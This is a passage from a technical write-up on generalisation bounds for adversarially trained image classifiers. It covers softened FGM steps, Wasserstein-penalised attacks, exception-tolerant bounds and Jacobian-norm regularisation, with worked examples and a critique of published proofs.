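The jump comes from dividing the gradient by its length. Without the division, the attack is δ = αg for a fixed α, and the perturbations for two networks differ by exactly α‖g − g′‖₂. No published generalisation theorem seems to cover this attack, but replacing 2ε/κ with α in the proof of Farnia and colleagues gives a bound. The activation must still be smooth, because the proof requires a bound on ‖g − g′‖₂.

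A long gradient could carry the input out of the permitted region, so any perturbation longer than ε has to be shortened to ε. This is a projection onto a ball, which never moves two perturbations farther apart. The attack becomes

$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon\,g}{\max(\|g\|_2,\tau)},\qquad \tau=\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

The surrogate matches FGM whenever the gradient has norm at least τ. Below τ, smaller gradients give smaller steps, and a zero gradient leaves the input unchanged.

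A plain gradient step is weak against confident networks because its length shrinks with the loss gradient. If the earlier linear classifier's weights are multiplied by 10, the margin is 15 and the loss gradient has length 0.000011. A Euclidean FGM step with ε = 0.5 lowers the margin by 18.2, so the classifier gets the example wrong and the loss rises to 3.24. A plain step with α = 0.5 lowers the margin by only about 0.0002. Moving the input as far as the FGM step does would take α ≈ 45,000, which equals ε/κ for κ = 0.000011.

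### Softening the normalisation

Another option is to divide by the gradient's length plus a constant τ > 0, chosen in advance:

$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon\,g}{\|g\|_2+\tau}.$$

Let r = ‖g‖₂. A small change in g perpendicular to g changes g/(r + τ) by 1/(r + τ) times as much, and a small change in only the length of g changes it by τ/(r + τ)² times as much. Neither factor exceeds 1/τ, so the map g ↦ g/(r + τ) is 1/τ-Lipschitz, even at g = 0. The constant τ can therefore replace κ in the bound. This result is also derived here rather than taken from a published theorem.

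The softened step raises the linearised loss by εr²/(r + τ), while FGM raises it by εr. The difference is

$$\varepsilon r-\frac{\varepsilon r^2}{r+\tau}=\frac{\varepsilon\tau r}{r+\tau}<\varepsilon\tau.$$

The table shows the step length and the increase in linearised loss that the attack gives up, for ε = 0.5.

| Gradient length | Step, τ = 0.1 | Given up, τ = 0.1 | Step, τ = 0.01 | Given up, τ = 0.01 |
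|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.495 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.455 | 0.0045 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.045 | 0.0005 |

In the three-layer example with spectral norms of 1, τ = 0.1 multiplies the complexity term by 16 and τ = 0.01 multiplies it by 151, just as the same values of κ would. The plain step with shortening is slightly better than the softened one because it has the same Lipschitz constant but loses at most ετ/4.

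The smoothness constant can guide the choice of τ. For FGM, the shortfall from the worst-case loss is at most βε², and softening adds at most ετ. Setting τ = β̄ε keeps the total below 2β̄ε² and reduces the factor 1 + εβ̄/τ to 2. With ε = 0.05 and β̄ = 3, τ is 0.15 and the shortfall is at most 0.015. The corresponding factor in the FGM theorem would be 151 if κ were 0.001. The advantage disappears for larger weights, because spectral norms of 2 raise β̄ to 112 and the shortfall bound to 0.56.

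Softening the attack step can barely reduce the linearised loss but greatly reduce the actual loss. In the example with a margin of 15, softening lowers the linearised loss by less than 0.000006, but the actual loss stays near zero instead of rising to 3.24. Using the gradient of the margin instead of the cross-entropy fixes this example, because the margin's gradient has length 36.4 and the softened step is then almost the full 0.5. With more than two labels, the strongest wrong label can change abruptly, so the attack would need a separate step for each wrong label.

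The sign step can also be softened. Replacing sign(gᵢ) with gᵢ/(|gᵢ| + τ) removes the need for every gradient coordinate to be large, but it can reduce the attack's first-order loss increase by up to dετ. Keeping this reduction below 0.05 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 requires τ of about 0.0005. With the earlier loss 1 + x₁ + θx₂ + x₁x₂, the FGSM loss jumped between 1.75 and 1.25 when θ changed sign. For ε = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the softened loss stays at about 1.495 across the sign change, still below the worst-case loss of 1.75, because the attack barely perturbs the second coordinate.

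The dependence on 1/τ comes from the PAC-Bayes proof. If a proof instead covers the weight space with a grid, 1/τ only determines how fine the grid must be, so it appears inside a logarithm. The same is true of 1/κ when a uniform κ exists. But the bound then grows like √(k/n) for k weights and n training images. This is already about 6 with 1.84 million weights and 50,000 images.

### Charging the attacker for distance

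Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, introduced the penalised attack behind Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM). They consider an attacker who may move some images further than others, subject to a limit on the average cost. To make the problem tractable, they replace the limit with a price λ. With half the squared distance as the cost, the penalised loss is

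$$\phi_\lambda(x,y)=\max_{\delta}\Big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2\Big].$$

For a perturbation of size at most ε, the penalty is at most λε²/2 per image, so the worst-case loss never exceeds φ_λ + λε²/2. A bound on the expected penalised loss therefore gives an upper bound on the robust risk, whereas a bound on the FGM loss alone does not.

The attack is stable if λ is larger than the smoothness constant β. At the best perturbation, the slope of the loss balances the slope of the penalty, so δ equals the loss gradient at x + δ divided by λ. Suppose that the gradients of f and f′ differ by at most Δ at any one input. Their attacked inputs may also differ, which changes the gradient by at most β‖δ − δ′‖₂. Therefore

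$$\|\delta-\delta'\|_2\le\frac{\Delta+\beta\|\delta-\delta'\|_2}{\lambda},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\|\delta-\delta'\|_2\le\frac{\Delta}{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Farnia and colleagues obtain 1/(λ − β̄) in place of ε/κ because nothing here is divided by the length of a gradient. The factor in their theorem becomes λ/(λ − β̄). For β̄ = 3, this factor is 2 at λ = 6 and 11 at λ = 3.3.

If λ is too small, the penalised objective can have several peaks. Suppose the loss near x = 0 is 2 − cos x + θx, for which β = 1. With λ = 2, changing θ from 0.001 to −0.001 moves the attacked input by about 0.002. With λ = 0.5, the objective has peaks near 1.90 and −1.90, and which one is higher depends on the sign of θ. The same change in θ then moves the attacked input from one peak to the other, a distance of about 3.8.

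The theorem requires a much larger λ than the experiments used. On CIFAR-10, Farnia and colleagues set λ to 0.002 times the average image length, or about 0.098. Even a three-layer network in which each layer has spectral norm 1 requires λ above 3. If the three spectral norms were equal, each would have to be less than about 0.49 to bring β̄ below 0.098.

A larger λ also weakens the attack, because no perturbation is longer than P/λ. For the three-layer network this bound is less than 1/3, and the attack moves images that the network classifies confidently much less. Sinha and colleagues therefore offer their guarantees for small to moderate amounts of robustness. They also show that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard, which is why they recommend smooth activations.

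WRM is also slower than FGM, taking 3,076 seconds to train AlexNet compared with 407. Capping the spectral norms raised AlexNet's test accuracy under WRM from 0.61 to 0.65, but left the ELU version, whose activation satisfies the theorem's assumptions, at 0.60.

### Allowing a few short gradients

A weaker assumption could perhaps allow the gradient magnitude to fall below κ on a set of examples with small probability q. If the loss lies between 0 and C, these examples contribute at most qC to the average loss, which is 0.01 for q = 0.01 and C = 1.

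The difficulty is that the set depends on the network. The network is fitted to the training images, so it could have large gradients at every one of them and small gradients almost everywhere else. Measuring gradients on held-out images can rule this out for one trained network, but a generalisation theorem requires ruling it out for every network in the class at once.

One can derive such a bound from the standard Rademacher theorem. Let ψ be a function of gradient length that equals 1 up to κ, falls in a straight line to 0 at 2κ, and stays there. With probability at least 1 − η, every network f satisfies

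$$\Pr\big[\|g_f\|_2<\kappa\big]\le\frac{\#\{i:\|g_f(x_i)\|_2<2\kappa\}}{n}+2\,\mathcal R_S(\psi)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2n}},$$

where g_f is the loss gradient of f and 𝓡_S(ψ) is the Rademacher complexity of the values ψ(‖g_f‖₂) over the class. Since ψ has slope 1/κ, this complexity can be as much as 1/κ times that of the gradient lengths themselves. The 1/κ has returned, but κ is now a threshold that the theorist chooses, and a few images with tiny gradients no longer ruin the bound.

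The rest of the proof must also allow for exceptions. The PAC-Bayes step that Farnia and colleagues use requires noise in the weights to leave the scores almost unchanged at every input. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, avoid a similar requirement for networks without an attacker. They assume that no hidden unit's input is too close to zero, so that small noise cannot switch a ReLU unit on or off. They assume this only for the training images, since assuming it for test images would be "cheating", and then prove that it also holds for most new images.

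The proof works upward one layer at a time. If the condition holds in the lower layers, noise barely changes the inputs to the next layer's units on either training or test images, so a PAC-Bayes bound can extend the next layer's condition from training images to new ones. The argument treats noise at each input separately, so no single noise level has to be safe for every possible input.

The resulting bound avoids the product of spectral norms, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest unit input on the training set. On MNIST this made it orders of magnitude larger than earlier bounds, although it grew more slowly with depth and was smaller at 28 layers. Leaving out the 5% of training images with the smallest unit inputs would have reduced the term that depends on them by orders of magnitude, but the theorem does not allow exceptions. A version for loss gradients would have the same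 problem if it used the shortest gradient on the training set. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses the technique for properties that hold on most training data and then on most test data, which is closer to what an FGM theorem needs. No published proof appears to apply this technique to loss gradients.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies convolutional networks of fixed depth with random weights and smooth activations. It shows that if the activation's slope never falls below a positive constant, then with high probability over the weights, the output's gradient is bounded away from zero at every input at once. This is because each layer shrinks the gradient by at most a fixed factor during backpropagation.

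The same reasoning would apply to trained networks whose layers never widen, if training kept every singular value above a constant. With three layers, singular values of at least 0.5 and activation slopes of at least 0.5, the gradient of a single output is at least 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. But an output whose gradient is never zero has no peaks or troughs, so a two-label network could not surround a bounded region of one label with the other, because its score would need a peak or trough inside that region. The gradient of the cross-entropy would still shrink as predictions became more confident.

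### Penalising the gradient's length

The length of a gradient changes continuously even near zero, where its direction can jump, because ‖g‖₂ and ‖g′‖₂ never differ by more than ‖g − g′‖₂. The linearised worst-case loss, ℓ + ε‖g‖₂, therefore needs no κ. In the earlier example with the loss 1 + θx + x³, the FGM loss jumped by 0.25 when θ changed sign, but the linearised loss stays at 1.0005. If the loss has smoothness constant β, the linearised loss is within βε²/2 of the true worst-case loss.

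Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, bound a related loss. They penalise the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every input coordinate. For Euclidean attacks, the loss is

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\frac{\mu\varepsilon K^2}{2}\|J\|_F^2,$$

where K limits how fast the loss changes with the scores and μ is an adjustable strength. For sup-norm attacks, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute entries of J. Developers can minimise this loss directly, so the theory covers the loss they train on. The penalty also keeps working on confident images, where the cross-entropy gradient is small but the Jacobian may be large.

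Wu and Li call this loss an approximate upper bound on the worst-case loss. The derivation gives an upper bound on the linearised loss only with μ = 1 and an added constant ε/2, which they drop. Their Euclidean experiments used μ = 0.02 and μ = 0.2. In the runs they plotted, the loss under PGD still stayed below the penalised loss.

Their theorem needs upper limits on the weights and on the average Jacobian norm over the training sample, but no lower limit on any gradient. Its bound grows like √(k/n) for k weights and n training examples. Their test network has about 109,000 weights and was trained on 1,000 images, so √(k/n) is about 10, too large for an informative bound. The limit on the average Jacobian norm also makes the class of networks depend on the sample, but the standard Rademacher theorem requires a class fixed in advance. Using the same limit for all samples does not remove this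 dependence.

A more serious problem is that the proof treats the Jacobian of a ReLU network as a Lipschitz function of the weights. Wu and Li assume that no unit's input is exactly zero, but a small change in the weights can still change the input's sign. For example, in the network max(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, 0) at x = (1, 1), if w = (1, −0.999), the unit's input is 0.001 and the squared length of the gradient is about 2. If w = (1, −1.001), the input is −0.001 and the gradient is zero. With an output weight of 1, the published inequality allows a change of only about 0.03. A smooth activation would remove the jump, but another part of the proof uses an identity that holds for ReLU and not for smooth activations in general.

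The penalty improves robustness in the paper's MNIST experiments. The table gives the penalty strength as με and the accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Attack | Strength | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 81.8% | 69.2% | 12.6 |
| Euclidean, ε = 0.5 | 0.01 | 100% | 86.7% | 13.3 |
| Euclidean, ε = 0.5 | 0.1 | 98.9% | 87.6% | 11.3 |
| Sup norm, ε = 0.03 | 0 | 84.7% | 70.3% | 14.4 |
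| Sup norm, ε = 0.03 | 0.001 | 100% | 87.2% | 12.8 |
| Sup norm, ε = 0.03 | 0.005 | 99.7% | 88.7% | 11.0 |

At the stronger settings, test accuracy rose by about 18 points, while the gap narrowed by only 1.3 points for the Euclidean attack and 3.4 for the sup-norm attack. Most of the gain therefore also appeared in accuracy on the attacked training images. The experiments did not include adversarially trained networks for comparison.

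*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises a different norm of the input Jacobian and reports better accuracy and robustness in experiments on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves a robust generalisation bound for graph neural networks, using derivatives with respect to the weights instead of the input.
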